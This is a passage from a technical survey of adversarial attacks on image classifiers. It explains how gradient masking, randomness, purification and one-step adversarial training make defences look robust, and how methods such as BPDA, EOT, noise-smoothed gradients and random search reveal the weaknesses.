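In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) introduce jumps on purpose by replacing each ReLU layer with one that keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1, a layer computes the values 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and −3. The output is 3.00. If a tiny change to the input swaps the two values, the output becomes −3.00.

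The gradient of such a network is usually not zero, but it is valid only on a tiny piece of the input space. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a layer with random weights, these pieces get smaller as the layer gets wider. They argue that training still works because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change than when the input does.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the margin of a trained k-winners-take-all network along a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant between repeated jumps to new levels, all within a 0.1% change to the input. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

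### Replacing the derivative: BPDA

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for attacking models with a non-differentiable part.

1. Run the real model forwards, including the undifferentiable part.
2. Backpropagate through the other layers as usual.
3. At the undifferentiable part, use the derivative of a smooth function that approximates it.
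4. Take an ordinary attack step with the resulting gradient.

If the part changes its input only slightly, the identity function is a natural stand-in. It has a further justification for rounding, because adding uniform random noise of up to half a rounding interval in either direction before rounding makes the average rounded value exactly equal to the original number.

Suppose the "day" and "night" classifier rounds both pixels to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before computing its logits. The true gradient is zero, so PGD can't move. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture, so it darkens both pixels. The table shows the run with sign steps of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

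| Step | Picture | Rounded picture | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.35) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 4 | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 5 | (0.35, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.75 |

The attack succeeds at the fifth step, although only two of the five steps change the loss. An attack that shortens its steps whenever the loss stops rising, as Auto-PGD does, could slow down here even though the steps are making progress.

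The forward pass has to use the real model. The picture (0.39, 0.29) fools the classifier without rounding, but rounding turns it into (0.50, 0.25), which the real classifier still labels "day". Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. It can fail if no simple function resembles the non-differentiable part. Xiao and colleagues expected k-winners-take-all to resist BPDA because errors would accumulate from approximations in every layer.

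### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA and related methods on the nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means their design made the gradients useless to an attacker, whether or not the designers intended it. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

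| Defence | Dataset | What interferes with the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Pixel values become rows of zeros and ones | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | A detector measures distances to neighbouring inputs | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Compression, rounding and random reconstruction | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Neurons switch off at random | 0% |
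| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | The image changes at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | A long computation makes the image more typical | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | A long search finds a similar generated image | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 15% |

The attacks used different budgets, so the accuracies can't be used to rank the defences. The attack on cascade adversarial training, for example, had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about half the 0.031 used for ordinary adversarial training.

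The measured robustness of thermometer encoding depended heavily on the choice of attack. With ten levels, the encoding represents the pixel value 0.66 as six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers attacked it with a method made for such discrete codes and measured 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 1% at less than half that budget. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than with adversarial training alone. The designers had trained this version against their own weaker attack, which probably left it vulnerable to the stronger one.

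The identity function was a good enough stand-in for JPEG compression, for rounding, and for PixelDefend, whose accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random draws to attack the defences that use randomness. Evading the detector took no special attack, because it missed adversarial examples made to fool the unprotected classifier with high confidence.

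Defense-GAN, which partly succeeded as a defense, replaces each image with a similar one found by searching a generative model's outputs. Some of those outputs are themselves adversarial examples, and a perfect search would leave them unchanged, giving no protection. The actual search is imperfect and often alters them, and BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that the two adversarial training papers had claimed. For those two, 47% and 15% remain upper bounds on robust accuracy. The study covers one year of one conference, but it included every accepted defence of this type, so the high share of obfuscated gradients isn't a result of selecting weak defences.

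### Smoothing the loss with noise

An attacker who has no stand-in for one part can smooth the whole loss instead. Let u be a random vector with independent standard Gaussian entries, and let s set the size of the noise. The smoothed loss at x is the average of L(x + su) over all draws of u. It has a gradient even where L jumps:

∇(smoothed loss) = the average of L(x + su) u / s.

The formula contains no derivative of L. Moving x only shifts the cloud of random points, so the derivative acts on the Gaussian density that weights them, and this produces the factor u/s. In practice, attackers reduce the error by using each draw twice, in opposite directions, and averaging

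(L(x + su) − L(x − su)) u / (2s).

At each step, the attack draws many vectors u, evaluates the loss at both points for each u, averages the results and moves along the estimate.

The noise has to be large enough to reach the jumps. Suppose the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when an input rises above 0.1, and the attacker is at 0. With s = 0.1, about 16% of draws land beyond the jump, and the smoothed loss has a slope of 2.4. With s = 0.02, only about one draw in 3.5 million lands beyond it, so the loss looks flat in a sample of practical size. Noise that is too large averages away small adversarial regions.

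For a loss with kinks but no jumps, averaging ordinary gradients at the noisy points gives the same result. At (0.01, 0), beside the ridge, averaging with s = 0.1 changes the gradient from (−10, 1) to about (−0.8, 1). As the search approaches the ridge, the average turns towards (0, 1), and each step of 0.01 raises the loss by almost 0.01. For a loss with jumps, the two averages differ. A staircase is flat between its jumps, so its gradients average to zero, even though the smoothed staircase has a slope.

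Tramèr and colleagues defeated k-winners-take-all with noise of this kind. On CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ∞ budget and a noise standard deviation of 8/255, with 20,000 samples per step and 100 steps. Xiao and colleagues had reported accuracies under attack of 13.1% for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, so the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues describe their estimate as finite differences, but their printed formula averages gradients, so it isn't clear which version produced these figures.

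*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a SecML-Torch software tutorial, repeats the experiment on five images with an estimate based on loss values alone. PGD left all five correctly classified when it returned its last point, and three when it returned the best point it had visited. The smoothed attack, with 300 samples per step, left one correctly classified. Five images are too few for a reliable percentage, but the two PGD results show that on a jagged loss an attack can find an adversarial example and then step away from it.

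The main drawback of estimating the gradient from random samples is the number of model evaluations. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues used two million samples per image. The estimated direction is less accurate with fewer samples or more inputs. For a linear loss with d inputs and M random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + d/M). For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.30 with 300 directions and 0.87 with 10,000. For a 224×224-pixel colour photograph, it is only 0.25 with 10,000 directions.

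### Searching without a gradient

Random search avoids estimating a gradient at all. The best-known example is the Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*. It is the gradient-free member of Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble. Under an ℓ∞ budget it repeats these steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the square's side shrinks on a fixed schedule.
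2. Set the changes to the pixels inside it to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model, and keep the new image only if the loss has improved.

The attack always uses the full budget, which makes sense for a nearly linear loss because its maximum over the ℓ∞ ball lies at a corner. The ball has many corners, and using square patches narrows the search to changes that convolutional networks tend to respond to, since their filters cover small blocks of neighbouring pixels.

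On ImageNet, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of this kind. On some benchmarks, it also succeeded more often than white-box gradient attacks.

Random search can take many queries on difficult images, and *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that its performance varies between models and that it may be inefficient for targeted attacks. It also needs scores that respond to small improvements. If a model returns only a label or coarsely rounded scores, most trial squares leave the loss unchanged and give the search no guidance. Random search also cannot correct a badly chosen loss, as with the dummy-class defences.

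A transferred perturbation is easier to find, since the attacker computes it on another model, but it is often weaker. Xiao and colleagues tested their defence with perturbations from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Transfer works best between nearly identical models, such as a full-precision network and its rounded version.

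### Changing as few inputs as possible

The loss can be smooth while the limit on the perturbation is not. The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many input numbers change, regardless of how much they change. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one number changes and stays constant as that number changes further, so its derivative is zero or undefined.

For a linear loss, the best ℓ0 step changes the inputs that would raise the loss most if each moved as far as its valid range allows. The gradient in the earlier example was (3, −1, 0.5). If the first pixel is at 0.95 and the others are at 0.5, fully brightening the first raises the loss by only 0.15, while fully darkening the second raises it by 0.5. An attacker who may change one pixel should therefore choose the second, despite its smaller gradient entry. This calculation is unreliable on a real network, because a pixel may cross its whole range and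 the gradient describes only small changes.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

the sum over all i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack divides this sum by the number of inputs, adds a penalty that is positive while the model's answer is correct and zero once it is wrong, and minimises the total. It therefore alternates between looking for an adversarial example and making the one it has found sparser.

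The smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes, each of which adds one to the ℓ0 norm. After every step, σ-zero resets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is adversarial and falls otherwise. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, the median perturbation changed 32 of the 3,072 input numbers with this rule and almost all of them without it.

Against the most robust of four CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero changed a median of 32 inputs, while a comparably fast gradient attack changed 52. A slower attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies changed 34, but on one ImageNet model it took 205 seconds per image, compared with 2.8 for σ-zero.

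Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with Sparse-RS, a random search for ℓ0 perturbations. They gave Sparse-RS 2,000 model evaluations, and σ-zero 1,000 evaluations and 1,000 backward passes. With 100 changed inputs allowed, σ-zero's success rate was 10 to 33 percentage points higher on all four ImageNet models. The models themselves had usable gradients, which random search didn't use. On one MNIST network with 24 changes allowed, however, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.9% of images and σ-zero on 98.1%.

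Finding the smallest ℓ0 perturbation is NP-hard, so σ-zero's counts are upper bounds on the true minimum.

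## Random defences and long computations

Some defences resize the image at random, add noise to it or switch off randomly chosen neurons, so the same image produces a different loss and gradient on each run. Others put the image through a long chain of steps before classifying it, so the gradient takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong. Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long chain of steps.

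### Averaging over the randomness

Let θ stand for all the random choices in one run, and L(x, θ) for the resulting loss. The gradient of L(x, θ) shows how to raise the loss for that θ, but the model will draw a new θ on the next run.

Suppose a random defence has two equally likely draws, with gradients (5, 1) and (−3, 1). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 who sees only the gradient (−3, 1) lowers the first pixel and raises the second. The loss then rises by 0.4 if the same draw comes up again and falls by 0.4 if it doesn't, so the average gain is zero. The average gradient is (1, 1), so an attacker who follows it raises both pixels and gains 0.2 on average.

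Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore aims at the average loss. Writing E for the average over θ,

∇E[L(x, θ)] = E[∇L(x, θ)].

If the defence's random draw θ has finitely many possible values with fixed probabilities, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. This also holds for continuous randomness if the loss is smooth with bounded slopes and the distribution of θ doesn't depend on x. At each step, the attacker draws N values of θ, averages their gradients and takes an ordinary attack step.

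The method can work even when these conditions fail. In stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine defences from 2018, the chance that a neuron switches off depends on its value and therefore on the input, so the averaged gradient omits a term. Athalye and colleagues still defeated it with ten draws per step. Its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step.

If the gradient from a single draw has covariance matrix Σ, the average of the gradients from N independent draws has covariance Σ/N (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025, *DiffBreak*). The typical error of the average is therefore proportional to 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

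For example, suppose each pixel's gradient entry is Gaussian, with a standard deviation five times its mean. The table shows how well a sign step based on N draws would do.

| Draws N | Standard deviation of the average, relative to the mean | Chance that a pixel's sign is right | Share of the best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% | 47% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 95% | 89% |
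| 128 | 0.44 | 99% | 98% |

Using more draws also strengthens the attack in practice. *DRIFT* (2025) reports results for PGD attacks that use 5, 10 and 20 draws per step against a random defence. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

Attackers can also average gradients across steps. If the steps are short, successive single-draw gradients come from almost the same point, so their errors partly cancel. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, using a defence that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction. PGD succeeded on every image both with 10 steps of five draws and 50 steps of one draw. They then repeated attacks on five published defences using one draw per step, in some cases with more or smaller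 steps, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. EOT helped only against defences with more randomness than these.

### One draw, many draws or the average

A random model may give different answers to the same picture, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose the model labels a perturbed image correctly on 90% of runs. The probability that it does so ten times in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while a majority vote over 11 runs would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

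Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this favours an attacker who can keep submitting the same image. A model that reuses the same random numbers every time always gives the same answer to the same image, so the attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for attacking the average prediction instead. If T is the random transformation and f the classifier, the average of f(T(x)) over all draws of T is a deterministic function of x. A perturbation counts as successful only if it changes the label given by this average, and the evaluator needs enough draws to estimate the average accurately. This test is right for a defender who averages many runs before answering. If the defender classifies after one run, the evaluator should also report how often an attacker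 would succeed with repeated tries.

The choice made no difference for one of the nine defences, which resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros at a random position, giving 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence's designers attacked it using a small, fixed selection of these combinations and measured 32.8% accuracy. EOT, with new combinations drawn at random at each step, reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs.

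Taking a majority vote over many random draws makes a random model more stable, but it can also remove the benefit of the randomness. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this with two classes of numbers, centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker can shift each number by 0.5, an undefended classifier keeps 82.2% of its correct answers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises this share to 84.0%, but lowers accuracy without an attack from 84.1% to 76.0%. Voting returns the two figures to 82.2% and 84.1%.

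### Gradients through a long loop

When a defence passes an image through many steps, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the derivative matrix of each step. If every step shrinks small changes by 10% in one direction and enlarges them by 10% in another, 100 steps multiply the gradient by 0.000027 in the first direction and by about 13,800 in the second. The second factor is about 500 million times the first, but 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so rounding can erase the smaller part wherever a pixel's gradient entry adds the two. The larger part may also be misleading, because a change that grows 13,800-fold can quickly leave the region where the linear estimate holds.

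Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop, written here as g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z, using the gradient of the classifier applied to h(z).

Suppose a loop runs before the "day" and "night" classifier and, in each of 100 steps, halves the picture's distance from the line x₁ = x₂. The loop's derivative across the line is about 10⁻³⁰. The attacker can set h(z) = (z, z), which the loop doesn't change, and the margin becomes 7z − 2.5. At z = 0.35 the margin is −0.05, so the classifier outputs "night". The picture (0.35, 0.35) is within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 of the original (0.6, 0.5).

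If the defence uses a generative model instead of the line, h is the generator and z is its input. The method can fail if the loop changes h(z), as the search in Defense-GAN often does. It can't be used against diffusion purifiers, because they add random noise to every image.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes the input with Gaussian noise u:

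noisy image = √α x + √(1 − α) u,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. It then removes the noise in small steps, 100 of them for CIFAR-10, and adds a little fresh noise at each. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, but too much of it would also destroy the content of the image.

Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.24%.

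Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure would have to store the internal values of all 100 network evaluations, which takes too much memory. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- **The adjoint method.** Nie and colleagues obtained the gradient by solving a second equation, which needs a fixed amount of memory. The result is accurate only if the numerical errors are small.
- **A shorter process.** *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) computes gradients through a similar process with fewer, larger steps.
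- **Checkpointing.** The program stores only the image after each step and reruns the step when it needs the internal values. This gives the exact gradient for about one extra forward pass.
- **BPDA with the identity function.** *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works poorly here, because diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially.

Kassis and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, found errors in the existing checkpointing programs. In some, the forward pass and the rerun probably rounded the time of each step differently. With DiffPure's usual settings, these tiny differences built up on a test image until the error was as large as the gradient. Another program took larger steps backwards than forwards.

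A third error affected purifiers that compare each intermediate image with the original input to preserve its content. This comparison gives the input another route to the output, and earlier programs left that route out of the gradient. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise, uses the input only in such comparisons, so the gradients its designers computed were meaningless. They reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%, but when the gradient included the missing route, a majority vote over 128 purified copies classified only 25.78% of images correctly.

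The next table compares earlier checkpointing results for DiffPure with those from the corrected gradients, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The larger classifier is a deeper and wider version of the smaller one.

| Classifier | The attack succeeds if the model is wrong on | Earlier robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | One purified copy of the final image | 62.11% | 48.05% |
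| Smaller | Any of 20 copies of the final image | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| Larger | Any of 10 copies at any attack step | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| Larger | A majority vote over 10 copies | Not measured | 39.45% |

The original 70.64% corresponds to the first row, so better gradients and settings lowered that figure by more than 22 points. Most of that drop didn't require exact gradients, since the shorter process had already given 48.28% in 2023. With only 256 test images, the standard error is about three points. In a majority vote over ten copies, exact gradients gave 39.45% and the shorter process gave 43.75%, a difference of 11 images.

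The 17.19% figure may also partly reflect random mistakes. The attack checked ten copies at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first mistake, so it could test up to 1,000 random purifications of an image. If purification caused a mistake on an unperturbed image once in 1,000 draws on average, that image would have a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 draws. Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack on a single copy, so the comparison doesn't separate the attack's effect from these random mistakes. The majority vote gives better evidence of the attack's effect. It was right on 91.02% of unperturbed images, and a vote over 128 copies was right on 47.72% under attack.

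DiffPure therefore still offers some resistance to this kind of attack, but almost none to another by Kassis and colleagues. That attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. It left 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. These figures don't replace those in the table, because the attack uses a different perturbation set. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under this attack, and substantially higher accuracy for a new purifier.

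Researchers disagree about how much of DiffPure's resistance comes from randomness. Lucas and colleagues measured 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time, and concluded that most of the protection comes from the denoising. Nie and colleagues found a larger effect. Replacing the random denoising steps with deterministic ones reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the random numbers and concludes that the models resist attacks mostly through randomness and do little to remove perturbations. All three results depend on gradients that were probably inaccurate, so they may partly reflect the quality of the attacks.

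### Compression-based purification

Compressing and decompressing an image can also remove a perturbation. Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested this on ImageNet in *Keep It Real* (2025), using neural networks trained to compress images. These defences use no randomness, so attacking them does not require EOT.

One of them, Hyperprior, seemed robust only because its gradients were masked. With a budget of 4/255, PGD using Hyperprior's own gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, compared with 78.73% without an attack. Replacing those gradients with random vectors made almost no difference. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's derivative in BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

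Another compressor, CRDR, has a setting that controls how realistic its output looks. At high realism, it replaces detail lost in compression with plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves.

| Accuracy of CRDR | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| PGD, 400 steps | 7.68% | 19.22% |

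The realistic version's higher starting accuracy explains only part of the gap, because after 400 steps it also keeps a larger share of its correct answers, 31% compared with 17% for the other version. Attacks on CRDR worked better with its own gradients, which lowered accuracy to 35.88% after ten steps, than with the imitation network's, which lowered it to 47.62%. For Hyperprior, the imitation network's gradients worked better.

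Some of CRDR's robustness therefore survived these tests, though 19.22% is only an upper bound. CRDR's loss was much rougher than that of the classifier alone, and the tests didn't include an attack that smooths the loss with noise. Adding CRDR to 11 classifiers already trained for robustness lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Does a costly attack count as a defence?

Defenders sometimes argue that an attack requires too much computation to be a threat. The random resizing paper called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible", and the PixelDefend paper dismissed differentiating through its purifier partly because of the computation required. EOT and BPDA soon made both attacks practical. Athalye and colleagues add that a model is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

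A defence that only makes attacks slower or more expensive can still protect a real system, because an attacker may have to act quickly, pay for each query or stop after a few failed attempts. In slides on the study of random defences, Gao concedes that such defences "still make black-box attacks harder". A defender who makes this claim should report the time, money or number of queries a successful attack takes, rather than a higher robust accuracy.

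For diffusion purifiers, that computation is modest. Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds per attack step with ten draws on one graphics processor, so 100 steps take less than half an hour per image. An attacker can do this in advance and reuse the result, but the defender has to purify every image, including the harmless ones, and purifying ten copies of one takes 6.5 seconds. Räber and colleagues estimate that one diffusion defence makes classification more than 7,200 times slower.

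The long computations also weaken evaluations. Nie and colleagues tested most of their models on 512 images and Kassis and colleagues used 256, although the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. Evaluators with limited computing time tend to use fewer steps and draws, which makes a defence look more robust than it is.

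## Differentiable models whose gradients mislead

A gradient attack can fail on a model that uses no rounding, randomness or long computation. The model's loss can have an accurate gradient of normal size at every point, but following that gradient can still lead away from the adversarial examples. Some training methods produce such models even when nobody intends it.

### How one-step training rewards a bent loss

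Adversarial training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on adversarial examples. PGD makes this slow because it needs many gradients per image, so faster methods use FGSM. They minimise the average over the training images of

L(x + ε sign(∇L), y).

The gradient ∇L also depends on the weights, so training can lower this average either by making the model robust or by changing the gradient's direction so that FGSM steps to a harmless point.

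Suppose an attacker can change one input number by δ, with a budget of 1, and a two-class model has the margin m = 1 + 2δ. FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the margin is −1 and the model is wrong. Now add a small wave:

m = 1 + 2δ − 0.3 sin(10δ).

The wave changes the margin by at most 0.3, but the wave's slope at δ = 0 is −3, so the margin's total slope there changes from 2 to −1. FGSM now moves to δ = 1.

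| δ | Loss without the wave | Loss with the wave |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Along the new FGSM direction, the loss rises slightly, peaks near δ = 0.08 and then falls almost to zero. The wave reduces the loss on the FGSM example from 1.31 to 0.04, so training would favour the wave even though the true worst case gets slightly worse. PGD with short steps stops at the small peak when it starts from the centre, but about 46% of random starts lead to a misclassification.

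### From a name to a mechanism

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their first example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored input and has no gradient. They also applied the term to training that protects a model only against very small perturbations.

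*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on a one-step attack can by itself cause gradient masking. It describes the bent loss as a degenerate global minimum of the training problem. Its main example was an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack, which takes a sign step of up to 16/256 towards the class the model gives the lowest probability. The table compares this network with an ordinary Inception v3. Both misclassify 22.0% of unaltered images.

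| Measurement | Ordinary network | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss after many steps | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under the one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Error under a random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

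The trained network's gradient was longer than the ordinary network's, so a flat or saturated loss doesn't explain the result. The attack in the last row moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half for a sign step. On the trained network it beat two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. In the one-number example, a random move of 0.5 followed by a gradient step of 0.5 reaches δ = −1 half the time, while FGSM never does.

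Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weak against other networks, so the trained network had not simply learned to recognise FGSM-style perturbations. An undefended Inception v4 had an error of 31.1% on them, compared with 39.2% on perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3.

Training on the random-step attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of that attack's examples but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD.

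### Catastrophic overfitting

The same failure can appear suddenly during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter named it catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They trained networks with FGSM from random starting points. This often works, but with a budget of 8/255, steps longer than 11/255 led to 0% robust accuracy.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a typical case on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 13, accuracy against ten-step PGD drops suddenly, while accuracy against FGSM jumps on both training and test images. Because FGSM accuracy also rises on test images, the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. Training on one-step DeepFool examples can fail in the same way.

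Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Two sets of weights saved just 100 batches apart already differed greatly:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy against ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
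| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy without an attack rises because the training attack has become harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images. The cosine starts to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, but measuring it once per epoch is too infrequent to catch this warning. A weak multi-step attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy after the collapse was 86% under an attack with three steps of 2/255.

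Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, blame an imbalance between the search for perturbations and the adjustment of the weights. The account by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that the collapse should lower the training loss, but Pan found no such reduction along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, while PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

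This comparison doesn't rule out the older account. An average of weights may have a lower loss than the network had just before it collapsed, so the comparison could hide an improvement in loss during the collapse. The jump in FGSM accuracy on training images also suggests that the bent loss has some benefit.

### The choice of norm and other remedies

Mehouachi and Jabari noted that FGSM training collapses under an ℓ∞ budget but not under an ℓ2 budget, so they trained networks with the best linear step for various ℓp norms. On CIFAR-10, training eventually collapsed with p of 32 or more but stayed stable with p of 2 or 4. However, these low values gave only 20% to 40% accuracy against 50-step PGD across the datasets tested.

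Their explanation is that the gradient becomes concentrated in a few pixels, so the sign vector points in a very different direction from the gradient. The angle between the two does widen sharply when training collapses, but the timing doesn't show which one causes the other. Changing the norm in the experiments also changes the size of the perturbation. With p = 4, a CIFAR-10 perturbation can be at most 13% as long in ℓ2 as a sign step with the same ε. Lower values of p may therefore prevent collapse partly because the training attack is weaker.

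The proposed remedy, an adaptive method, chooses p separately for each image so that the step's angle to the gradient is roughly 1% to 10% smaller than the sign vector's. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, accuracy against PGD was 0.08% after plain FGSM training, 16.5% after FGSM training from random starts, and 19.8% after training with the adaptive method. At 2/255, plain FGSM didn't collapse and did about as well as the adaptive method (38.2% and 37.9%).

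Other remedies detect the collapse by running PGD during training. Wong and colleagues stop training when PGD accuracy drops. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a method that checks for collapse every 20 batches and switches to PGD training until the network recovers. Pan resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value.

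The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Pan's comparison, measured under Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble with a budget of 8/255. Each result uses the weights that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the accuracy for plain FGSM training reflects its performance before any collapse.

| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% |
| FGSM from random starts | 43.1%, varying by about 5 points between runs |
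| FGSM with stronger noise | 47.8% |
| FGSM with a penalty for misaligned gradients | 48.0% |
| Pan's method, with resets | 50.5% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.5% |

Pan's method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although only one of those runs needed a reset. So few runs can't rule out occasional failures, and resets don't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

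### A front end that defeats PGD

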